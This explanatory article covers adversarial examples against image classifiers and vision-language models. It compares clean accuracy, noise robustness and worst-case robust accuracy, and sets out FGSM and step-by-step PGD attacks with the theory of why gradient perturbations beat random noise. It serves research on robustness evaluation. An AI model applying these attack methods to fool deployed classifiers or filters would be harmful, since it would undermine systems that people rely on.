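# Why good generalisation and noise robustness do not protect neural networks from adversarial examples

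## What do test accuracy, noise robustness and adversarial robustness each measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, without changing the input's true label. For example, an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to people, but the model labels it "aeroplane". Neural networks are prone to this failure even when they classify new photographs accurately, and even when heavy random noise leaves most of their answers unchanged.

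Accuracy on new data, resistance to random noise and resistance to deliberate changes are separate quantities, though they sound like degrees of the same one. Defining each of them clears up most of the confusion about adversarial examples.

### Images, losses and two kinds of gradient

A classifier receives an image as a vector x of d numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so each possible image is a point in a d-dimensional space. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, d = 784. For a photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, d = 150,528 at the usual input size.

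The network turns x into a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the returned class changes, for example from "cat" to "aeroplane". Its position depends on the network's weights θ, of which there may be millions. The loss L(θ, x, y) for a single prediction is small when the network gives the true label y a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls.

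Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the weights, θ. It uses the gradient over θ, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An attack uses the same network and loss, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and optimises over the input, as lecture notes from MIT explain. The attacker therefore needs the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each of the d input numbers. Backpropagation, which computes the training gradient, can also compute the input gradient with little computation.

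### Three probabilities and one error set

Test accuracy, noise robustness and adversarial robustness all depend on the error set E, the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this set to define both kinds of robustness, and test accuracy can be defined with it too.

| Quantity | Definition, for a random test input x | Usual way to estimate it |
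|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | probability that x lies outside E | classify unmodified test images |
| Noise robustness | probability that x plus random noise of a stated size lies outside E | classify many noisy copies of each test image |
| Robust accuracy at radius r | probability that E comes no closer to x than r | search for an error within r of each test image |

Clean accuracy and noise robustness are averages. Clean accuracy depends on the probability that a natural image falls in E, and noise robustness depends on the probability that a noisy image does, so a patch of errors that noise hits once in a million draws lowers accuracy under noise by only a millionth. Robust accuracy also averages over test images, but it scores each image by the worst point in the ball of radius r around it, so a single error anywhere in the ball makes the whole image count as an error. *Towards Deep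 Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses the same contrast in terms of the loss. Ordinary training is meant to minimise the average of L(θ, x, y), whereas a robust classifier needs a small average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every allowed perturbation δ.

If the noise never moves an image outside the ball of radius r, robust accuracy cannot exceed noise robustness, because an image with no errors in its ball is still classified correctly after the noise is added. The definitions do not guarantee the converse, that a classifier with high noise robustness also has high robust accuracy.

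A two-dimensional example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the input space is a square with sides of length 1, and test points are spread evenly over it. The classifier errs only on 100 vertical lines that cross the square, spaced 0.01 apart and each 0.00001 wide. The lines cover 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001 of the area, so clean accuracy is 99.9%. Noise large enough to move points past several lines also lands them on a line about once in a thousand tries. But no point in the square is more than 0.005 from a line, so robust accuracy at radius 0.005 is zero. Making the lines thinner pushes clean accuracy and noise robustness towards 100%, but robust accuracy stays at zero.

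Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this combination probabilistically stable and deterministically unstable. It occurs in real networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, which classified 94.85% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly; on those images it stayed correct for 97.64% of noisy copies, while gradient attacks limited to the same change per pixel value brought its accuracy to zero. (The noise figure can exceed the clean one because it leaves out images that the network already had wrong.)

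Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for probabilistic robustness, which requires a correct answer on most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. Zhang and colleagues use a version that measures the share of inputs for which noise causes an error no more often than some tolerance. At a tolerance of 1%, their ResNet-18 still scores 89.82%. This is stricter than a plain average because a very fragile image counts as a failure instead of having its errors averaged with those of sturdier images. But it still measures the volume of perturbations that cause errors. Every point in the ruled square would pass at a 1% tolerance, and for any tolerance above zero, one can draw the lines thin enough for every point to pass.

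### What counts as an error

The definitions above take for granted that somebody knows the true label of the perturbed image. Usually nobody does, and the literature has handled this in different ways. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the existing definitions by what they compare with the model's answer on the perturbed input x′:

- the model's own answer on the original x (prediction change);
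- the true label of the original x (corrupted instance);
- the true label of x′ itself (error region).

Only the error-region definition guarantees that the model has made a real mistake. When the perturbation radius is zero, it reduces to the usual test error. However, researchers normally cannot measure it because they have no labels for perturbed points (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019).

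In practice, researchers assume that the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows. If so, and if the model classified the original correctly, all three definitions agree. The assumption is reasonable for changes that a person can barely see, but it fails for large ones. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can be expected to label that. A robust accuracy figure is therefore meaningful only if its perturbation radius is stated and is too small to change the true label.

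### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Most research on adversarial examples measures the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The L-infinity norm is the size of its largest component, ignoring sign. For a four-pixel image, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of √0.04 = 0.2. The perturbation (0.2, 0, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm, but its L-infinity norm is twice as large because all of the change falls on one pixel.

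The L-infinity and L2 norms of a perturbation can differ greatly when it has thousands of components. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or eight of the steps between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. The L2 norm of random noise also grows with the number of components, d. Ford and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each component has a typical length of σ√d, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 5.54. "Noise of the same size as the attack" can therefore describe quite different experiments, depending on the norm.

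The limits are conventions. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, and people can easily read the digits after changes of about that size.

### FGSM and PGD

To show that robust accuracy is low, an attacker has to find the nearby errors. The simplest tool is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

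x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the input gradient, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. When no component of δ may exceed ε in size, that sum is largest if every δᵢ has size ε and the sign of gᵢ. For a gradient of (2, −0.5, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The third component moves as far as the first, even though it affects the loss 200 times less, because the L-infinity limit applies to each component separately. In the paper's best-known figure, a photograph of a panda, ε is 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, which is enough to change the network's answer. The small effects add up across a great many components because they all push the loss in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel.

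FGSM takes one step and trusts the straight-line approximation all the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region back into it. The full attack is as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
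2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every component by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any component that now differs from the original by more than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, and if need be start again from another random point.

For their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Seven steps could cover a distance of 14, so the search can reach the edge of the box, where the projection keeps it inside while it moves along the edge towards higher loss.

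Measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for errors. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had made more robust through adversarial training, which means training on perturbations computed afresh against the current model. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An attack can miss errors that exist, so a robust accuracy estimated in this way is an upper bound on the true figure. Ford and colleagues note that computing the exact figure means solving an NP-hard problem (one for which nobody knows an efficient general method) for every test point.

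Some evidence suggests that PGD does not miss much. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no method relying only on gradients would do significantly better. An isolated point with much higher loss could still exist in the box, since these results are evidence only about what such searches can find.

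### The 2013 result

Researchers had been studying hostile inputs to machine-learning systems since 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the puzzle of tiny perturbations, and the machine-learning conference ICLR credits the paper with helping to start the study of adversarial attacks and defences.

Szegedy and colleagues began from the rarely stated expectation that a network will give the correct class a high probability for any image very close to a training image. An imperceptible change does not alter what a picture shows, so it should not alter the network's answer. Arguments for why networks can recognise the same object from a new viewpoint, even though the two photographs differ greatly pixel by pixel, assumed that they could already handle this easier case.

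They tested this by looking for the smallest L2 perturbation r that would make the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong label, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, minimising c·|r| plus the loss for the wrong label and tuning the constant c until the network's answer changed to that label. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the day, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Larger random noise mostly did not change the answers of their MNIST networks. Networks trained on entirely different data also misclassified some of the altered images, so the cause could not be a quirk of one training run.

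Szegedy and colleagues asked how images indistinguishable from ordinary ones can confuse a network that generalises well. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet dense, as the rational numbers are dense among the reals. A test set would then almost never contain one, even though one lies beside virtually every test image. This reconciles high accuracy with nearby errors, but they offered it only as a possible explanation.

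Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction and found wrong answers in long unbroken stretches of the path, not in fine pockets scattered among correct ones. Ford and colleagues later drew two-dimensional slices through image space, each containing a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD. In the slices they presented as typical, both errors lay in the same connected region, whose edge was nearly straight and passed close to the clean image.

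## How large is the measured gap between random noise and gradient-crafted perturbations?

Random noise usually must be several times as long as an adversarial perturbation to cause more than a few errors, and on large photographs even ten times the length is rarely enough. The gap varies with the images, the network and how the experimenter counts errors.

### The first comparison, on handwritten digits

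Szegedy and colleagues tested noise alongside their attacks in 2013. They measured a perturbation's size as its root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels (√784 = 28 for an MNIST digit). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a size of about 0.1 on this scale, so noise and attacks are easy to compare.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each that misclassified only 1.54% of test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on training digits, and noise of 0.3 caused 4.3% errors. The paper also tested noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. This made the digits hardly readable,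 but 51% were still classified correctly. The adversarial perturbations shown alongside them were about a sixteenth of that size, and all of them caused misclassification.

The gap also appeared in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. Gradient-crafted perturbations with an average size of 0.062 made it misclassify every training digit. With random noise of size 0.1, its error rate was 5.0%, no worse than its ordinary training error of 6.7%.

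Another of their experiments keeps the size of the perturbation fixed and changes only its direction. They computed perturbations against one network, scaled them up to a size of 0.1, and tested the altered digits on a second network trained on the other half of the MNIST training set. The second network misclassified 43% of them. Gaussian noise of the same size raised its error rate only from 2.1% on clean test digits to 2.7%.

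### Two thousand random draws per image

All of those networks were small, and digits are simple images. Sutton and colleagues ran a larger comparison on photographs, in which they scaled the noise separately for each image:

1. Take a correctly classified image, compute its input gradient and scale the gradient to length 1.
2. Move the image in that direction, trying 256 evenly spaced distances up to an L2 norm of 5. Record the shortest distance ε at which the answer becomes wrong. An image with no such distance is not attackable and drops out.
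3. Draw 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times ε, and add each one to the original image.
4. Count the image as flipped if any of the 2,000 changes the answer.

Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so nearly every draw has almost the full permitted length.

They divided CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a separate convolutional network on each. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and with six classes of German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they tested two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 validation images. The results below are for test images. For the three smaller datasets, each figure is the median over the problems that pair consecutively numbered classes (nine problems for CIFAR-10).

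| Images | Clean accuracy | Attackable, of those classified correctly | Flipped by noise at 2ε, of those attackable | At 5ε | At 10ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
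| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.52% | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

Random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation flipped the predicted class of at most 0.26% of attackable test images in any of the 45 CIFAR-10 problems, and in many of them it flipped none.

The rule in step 4 makes noise look more harmful than it is. If a network correctly classifies 99.9% of noisy copies of an image, the chance that at least one of 2,000 draws causes an error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so the image will probably count as flipped. Sutton and colleagues give the error rates for two flipped images, both at ten times the attack length. For a picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 draws changed the answer (4.15%), and for an aeroplane, 4 did (0.2%). The 40.57% in the table is the share of attackable images for which at least one of 2,000 draws caused an error, not the error rate under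 noise.

The attack in step 2 also makes the gap look smaller than it is. It follows a single gradient in a straight line, and a better search might find an error closer to the image. In that case ε is too large, and noise described as ten times the attack's length is more than ten times as long as the shortest successful perturbation.

Results varied widely around the medians. Across the 45 CIFAR-10 problems, random noise ten times as long as the attack flipped from 4.73% of predictions (deer against horse) to 58.79% (dog against truck). This is partly because the noise was scaled to the attack. Successful attacks had an average L2 norm of 0.35 for cat against dog and 1.47 for automobile against horse, and noise ten times as long as a very short attack is still fairly mild. Pairs that were easy to attack therefore tended to seem robust to noise.

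The ImageNet networks were both the easiest to attack and the hardest to disturb with noise. An attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.1 succeeded against ResNet50 on 93.3% of images. Sutton and colleagues suggest that noise rarely flipped the networks' predictions because ImageNet inputs are large, with 150,528 numbers against 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and the advantage of the gradient direction over a random one grows with the square root of the input size.

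### Ten-class networks and newer models

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task, a WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network, had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity norm of 8/255. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks that is also used to score networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks. Attacks normally give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but an upper bound of zero is exact because accuracy cannot be negative. The attacks fooled the network on every test image that it had classified correctly.

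Zhang and colleagues also tested their ResNet-18 under much stronger noise. It scored 97.64% on noisy copies when the noise could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, but the score fell to 76.19% at 0.08, 61.65% at 0.10 and 47.07% at 0.12. Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength was more damaging, leaving 30.6% at 0.12. An ordinary image classifier is therefore robust to noise only up to a certain strength, which for this network is well below 0.12.

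Vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, show a similar gap between changes crafted from gradients and changes that are not. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compares PGD with ordinary JPEG compression, which, like random noise, does not use the network's gradients, though its changes are not random. The transformer ViT-B/16 classified 80.00% of clean images correctly, 70.66% after JPEG compression and 5.12% after PGD. The reported signal-to-noise ratios imply that compression changed the pixels roughly 2.7 times as much as PGD did.

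*Beyond False Stability* (2026) extends the noise measurements to a large version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Averaged over eight datasets of fine-grained categories, the model's accuracy on clean images fell only gradually as noise increased. Adding strong noise to attacked images substantially raised accuracy on them, but weak noise helped little. Noise can evidently make an adversarial perturbation ineffective while the model still recognises the clean image.

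In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Gaussian noise with strengths from 1/255 to 16/255 changed about half of the answers that vision-language models gave to questions about images. This was true whether the noise was limited to coarse patterns, limited to fine ones, or not limited at all. The result is hard to reconcile with the classifier results, where noise at the weaker end of that range does almost nothing. Some of the original answers may have been wrong, so not every change is a new mistake, and a test set full of borderline questions would raise the rate. But if the figure holds for ordinary images and questions, these models lack the noise robustness that makes the gap between random and adversarial perturbations so large in classifiers.

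### Comparing noise and attacks fairly

The measured gap depends heavily on how the noise and the attack are matched for size. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, an FGSM perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.74. Uniform noise within the same limit moves most values by less, so its L2 norm is only about 1.00. Matching the two by their L-infinity limit therefore gives the attack a perturbation 73% larger in L2 norm. A simple remedy is to use noise that moves every value by exactly 8/255, up or down at random. This noise matches FGSM in both norms, so any remaining difference in effect must come from the pattern of signs.

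Matching by L2 norm causes a different problem, because some attacks concentrate their change in a few pixels. Sutton and colleagues' attack on an aeroplane picture had an L2 norm of 0.39 and a largest single change of 0.05. One of the random perturbations had ten times the L2 norm, but its largest change was 0.37, only about seven times that of the attack. The attack on the cat picture had a larger L2 norm, so the noise was much stronger too, with changes of up to 1.83 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Clipping the results back into range would have made the noise milder, but Sutton and colleagues classified them unclipped, so some of their noisy inputs could not exist as image files.

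The 47.07% from Zhang and colleagues cannot be compared directly with the 40.57% from Sutton and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues report the average share of noisy copies that stay correct, while Sutton and colleagues report the share of images with at least one failure in 2,000. The two groups also leave out different images. Zhang and colleagues' noise scores exclude images that the network already had wrong, but their attack scores cover the whole test set. This makes little difference for their ResNet-18, whose noise score of 97.64% becomes about 92.6% when counted over all images. It would make a much larger difference for VGG19 on ImageNet, which gets a third of clean images wrong.

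*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the share of failing perturbations is the more practical measure where nobody is trying to cause errors, and that the worst case matters for security. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a score based only on Gaussian noise, defined as the level that a network's average error stays below in 95% of noisy trials. The score takes little compute and needs no access to the gradients, but a good result can be mistaken for worst-case robustness. The 2013 digit networks would do well on a test of this kind at moderate noise levels, although their robust accuracy was zero.

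A weak attack can make the gap look much smaller than it is. In the JPEG experiments, a ResNet-50 with 80.10% clean accuracy scored 66.29% after compression and 52.46% under one-step FGSM, a difference of 14 percentage points. Its accuracy fell to 9.67% under PGD and 3.82% under AutoAttack, which widens the difference to 62 points for AutoAttack.

Even a long run of PGD can overestimate a network's robustness, especially if the network was trained to resist attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Across eleven classifiers from RobustBench, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD. The choice of attack also changed a ranking. A WideResNet scored higher than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower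 under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). AutoAttack is not always the harsher test, however. In the JPEG experiments, a ResNet-18 kept 6.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 0.01% under PGD, although AutoAttack's perturbations were also smaller on average. The safest practice is to run several attacks with the same limit and count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them.

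## Why does a perturbation along the gradient do more than random noise of the same size?

To a first approximation, only the part of a perturbation that lies along the input gradient changes a model's score. A gradient attack's perturbation lies entirely along that direction. Random noise is spread across all directions in input space, so when there are thousands of dimensions, very little of it lies along the gradient.

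### The linear case

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, and chooses between two classes by whether the score is positive or negative. Here w is a list of d weights, and w·x is the sum of the input components, each multiplied by its weight. The gradient of the score is w at every point, and the decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm and θ is the angle between δ and w. If a perturbation of length r points along w, then cos θ = 1 and the score changes by r‖w‖, the largest change possible for that length.

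If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one points along w, then cos θ for a random direction is the first component of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's d components add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and a random perturbation of length r typically changes the score by only r‖w‖/√d. It is also as likely to move the score away from the boundary as towards it.

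A perturbation along the gradient therefore has √d times the effect of random noise of the same size. This factor is 28 for an MNIST digit (d = 784), about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and about 388 for an ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528).

The same result can be expressed as a distance. Let D be the distance from an image to the boundary, which is the size of its score divided by ‖w‖. An attack needs a perturbation of length D. Noise of length r moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a roughly normally distributed amount with standard deviation r/√d, so the image crosses only when the noise moves it more than D towards the boundary. This happens in about 16% of draws when r = √d × D, in 2.3% when r is half that length, and in about 3 in 10 million when r is a fifth of it.

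Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this law with explicit constants. They measured noise robustness as the greatest length of noise that changes the classifier's answer in no more than a chosen share of random draws. For a linear classifier and a share of 1%, they proved that this length is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the average distance to the boundary.

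They also trained a linear support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to an L2 norm of 1. The average adversarial perturbation had a length of 0.08, while noise reached the 1% threshold at 0.97, about 12 times as long. The normal approximation also predicts a ratio of 12 for 784 pixels (the square root of 784 is 28, divided by 2.33, the number of standard deviations that leaves 1% in one tail). Noise at the threshold was nearly as long as the image vector itself, and longer than the average distance of 0.72 from a training digit to its nearest neighbour in the other class.

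Two more flexible classifiers, which used quadratic and cubic functions of the pixels, had average adversarial perturbations of 0.19 and 0.24. Their noise thresholds rose almost in proportion, to 2.15 and 2.51. The added flexibility moved the boundary two to three times further from the data, but the noise thresholds were still more than ten times as large as the adversarial perturbations.

### The same argument with a limit on each pixel

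Goodfellow and colleagues made the linear argument for the L-infinity norm. On a linear score, an FGSM step of size ε follows the signs of the weights and changes the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|), or εmd, where m is the average size of a weight. If m stays the same as pixels are added, the change in score grows in proportion to d while the L-infinity norm stays at ε.

With random signs instead, the changes mostly cancel, leaving a total of typical size ε‖w‖. If all the weights have the same size, this equals εm√d, so the attack again changes the score √d times as much as random signs typically do. Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε is 8/255. The attack changes the score by 0.96, and random signs typically change it by 0.017.

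Unequal weights reduce the advantage, because the L-infinity limit is the same for every pixel and the attacker can't change useful pixels more than useless ones. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the advantage is about 0.8√d, which is 44 for CIFAR-10 and 310 for ImageNet. The advantage over uniform noise within the same limit is larger, because uniform noise has a smaller L2 norm than random signs.

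Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on logistic regression, another linear classifier, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the square-root law for both uniform and Gaussian noise, provided that w points in a random direction, and extends it to classifiers whose boundaries are approximately flat near the image.

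### Do neural networks behave like linear classifiers?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for a linear approximation to find adversarial examples. Designers build networks from parts that are linear over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. When Goodfellow's team moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction, the ten class scores followed straight lines with occasional bends. A single FGSM step with ε = 0.25, which relies on the linear approximation, made the network misclassify 89.4% of test digits.

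That is good evidence that the network behaves almost linearly along the attack direction. But random noise also moves the input in all the other directions, and it must be much larger to cause an error. The square-root law therefore holds only if the decision boundary stays roughly flat over long distances perpendicular to the attack direction.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat it has to be. They studied a mixture of noise and attack that they called semi-random noise:

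1. Pick m random directions in input space. All the combinations of these directions form an m-dimensional subspace.
2. Search inside the subspace for the shortest perturbation that changes the model's answer.

If m = d, the search covers the whole input space and finds the ordinary adversarial perturbation. If m = 1, it covers only one random line. For values in between, the attacker can choose any direction within a random m-dimensional subspace.

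If the decision boundary is flat, with normal vector w, a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space captures about m/d of the squared length of w. The smallest perturbation within the subspace that crosses the boundary is therefore about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, that is only about ten times as long. An attacker confined to such a subspace can still do far better than random noise, which on ImageNet would need to be hundreds of times as long as the smallest perturbation.

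For curved boundaries, the theorem requires a limit on curvature. To measure it, take a point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on one side. Do this on both sides, keep the smaller ball, and repeat for every point on the boundary. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest ball found, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The law holds, up to constants and with high probability, if

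κ × D ≤ 0.2 × m/(ζd),

where ζ is a correction factor close to 1 when m is large. For m = d/100 and ζ = 1, the smallest ball must have a radius of at least 500D.

The condition gets stricter as m shrinks because a perturbation in the random subspace has to travel further to reach the boundary, about √(d/m) × D. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a straight line by about t²/(2R), so it has curved away by about dD²/(2mR) where the perturbation meets it. This is small compared with D only if R is much larger than dD/(2m). For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, even with ζ set to 1, the condition requires a radius above 15,000D. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates it may still follow the law.

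Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on two versions of the small convolutional network LeNet and two larger networks trained on ImageNet. For 1,000 random images per network, they found the shortest perturbation in the full space and in a random subspace, then divided the ratio of the two lengths by the predicted √(d/m), so that a result of 1.00 means perfect agreement.

| Network | m = d/4 | d/16 | d/36 | d/64 | d/100 |
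|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio, √(d/m) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| LeNet, MNIST: measured ÷ predicted | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The agreement is within 10% everywhere, though individual images vary more (the standard deviation at d/100 is 0.34 for MNIST and 0.06 to 0.19 for the others). The test stops at 1% of the dimensions, which is about 31 random directions on CIFAR-10 and 1,505 on ImageNet, so it does not cover purely random noise. An average over single random lines would be of little use anyway, because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary and would make the average infinite if the boundary were perfectly flat.

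The worst-case perturbation, the best combination of ten random directions and purely random noise could each make VGG-F classify one photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke. The random noise was plainly visible. The perturbation from ten random directions was much less visible, as expected if using ten directions reduces the required length by a factor of about three.

They also built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. It had 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, so the law predicts a perturbation about 15 times as long as the worst case. Adding a faint combination of these words to a photograph made a network misclassify it as a pineapple, though the photograph looked unchanged. The subspace was not truly random, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the result shows that an attacker needs little control over the perturbation.

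### How often does noise cross a flat boundary?

The square-root law gives the length that noise needs. Sutton and colleagues asked instead how often noise of a given length succeeds. Their first theorem considers an image at distance D from a flat boundary and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around it, where r is at least D. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most

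½ × (1 − D²/r²)^(d/2).

The boundary cuts a cap off the ball, and only noise that lands in the cap changes the answer. The cap fits inside half of a smaller ball centred on the boundary, with radius √(r² − D²). The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so dividing the volume of the half-ball by that of the original ball gives the formula.

The probability falls exponentially as the dimension d grows. For noise ten times as long as the attack, the probability is at most about 1% for MNIST and 1 in 10 million for CIFAR-10, and it is below 10⁻³²⁸ for ImageNet.

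The formula agrees with the square-root law. When r is much larger than D, it is close to ½ × exp(−dD²/(2r²)), which depends only on √d × D/r. The chance of success therefore stays the same if the length of the noise grows in proportion to √d. If the length is fixed, the chance quickly falls towards zero as d increases.

The exponential fall also requires D to stay the same as d increases. Sutton and colleagues give an example where D shrinks. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball, and the boundary is the flat face between them. In high dimensions, most of a half-ball's volume lies within about 1/√d of its flat face, so typical points get closer to the boundary as d grows. Noise of a fixed length then changes the classifier's answer for a roughly constant share of points, however large d is. Such a classifier would visibly fail a noise test, whereas networks whose images lie a small but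 definite distance from the boundary pass it and remain vulnerable to attack.

### Testing the flat model on real networks

At first sight, the flat model fails badly on the CIFAR-10 noise measurements. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the true distance, noise ten times as long as the attack would have to land 5.5 standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it. That happens about once in 70 million draws, so with 2,000 draws per image, noise should flip about one attackable image in 36,000. In the experiment, it flipped between 5% and 59% of attackable images, depending on the class pair. The median was 29% over all 45 pairs and about 41% over the nine pairs in the earlier table.

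One possible cause is that the attack, which followed a single gradient direction, overstated the distance. The predicted flip rate is extremely sensitive to that distance. If the true distance is 61% of the recorded one, noise needs to land only 3.4 standard deviations out, which happens about once in 2,900 draws. An image tested with 2,000 draws then has an even chance of flipping at least once, so an error of this size is enough to explain flip rates in this range.

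Sutton and colleagues gave exact counts for the cat and the aeroplane, which allow a similar estimate. If the boundary is flat, the error rates of 4.15% for the cat and 0.2% for the aeroplane imply true distances of about 31% and 52% of the recorded ones. The paper shows these two images because noise did change their predicted class, so the recorded distances are probably more accurate for a typical image. But large errors in distance are plausible for an attack that never recomputes its gradient. For example, the ResNet-50 in the JPEG experiments looked far more robust under one-step FGSM than under PGD.

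The gaps between the distances the attack tested may add to the error for images very close to the boundary. These gaps were about 0.02, so the attack would record an image 0.002 from the boundary as roughly ten times further away. This could account for some of the rare flips by noise no larger than the attack's perturbation. If some ImageNet photographs lie almost on the boundary between two similar classes, it might also help explain why up to 2.5% of the ImageNet images flipped when the flat model predicts no flips.

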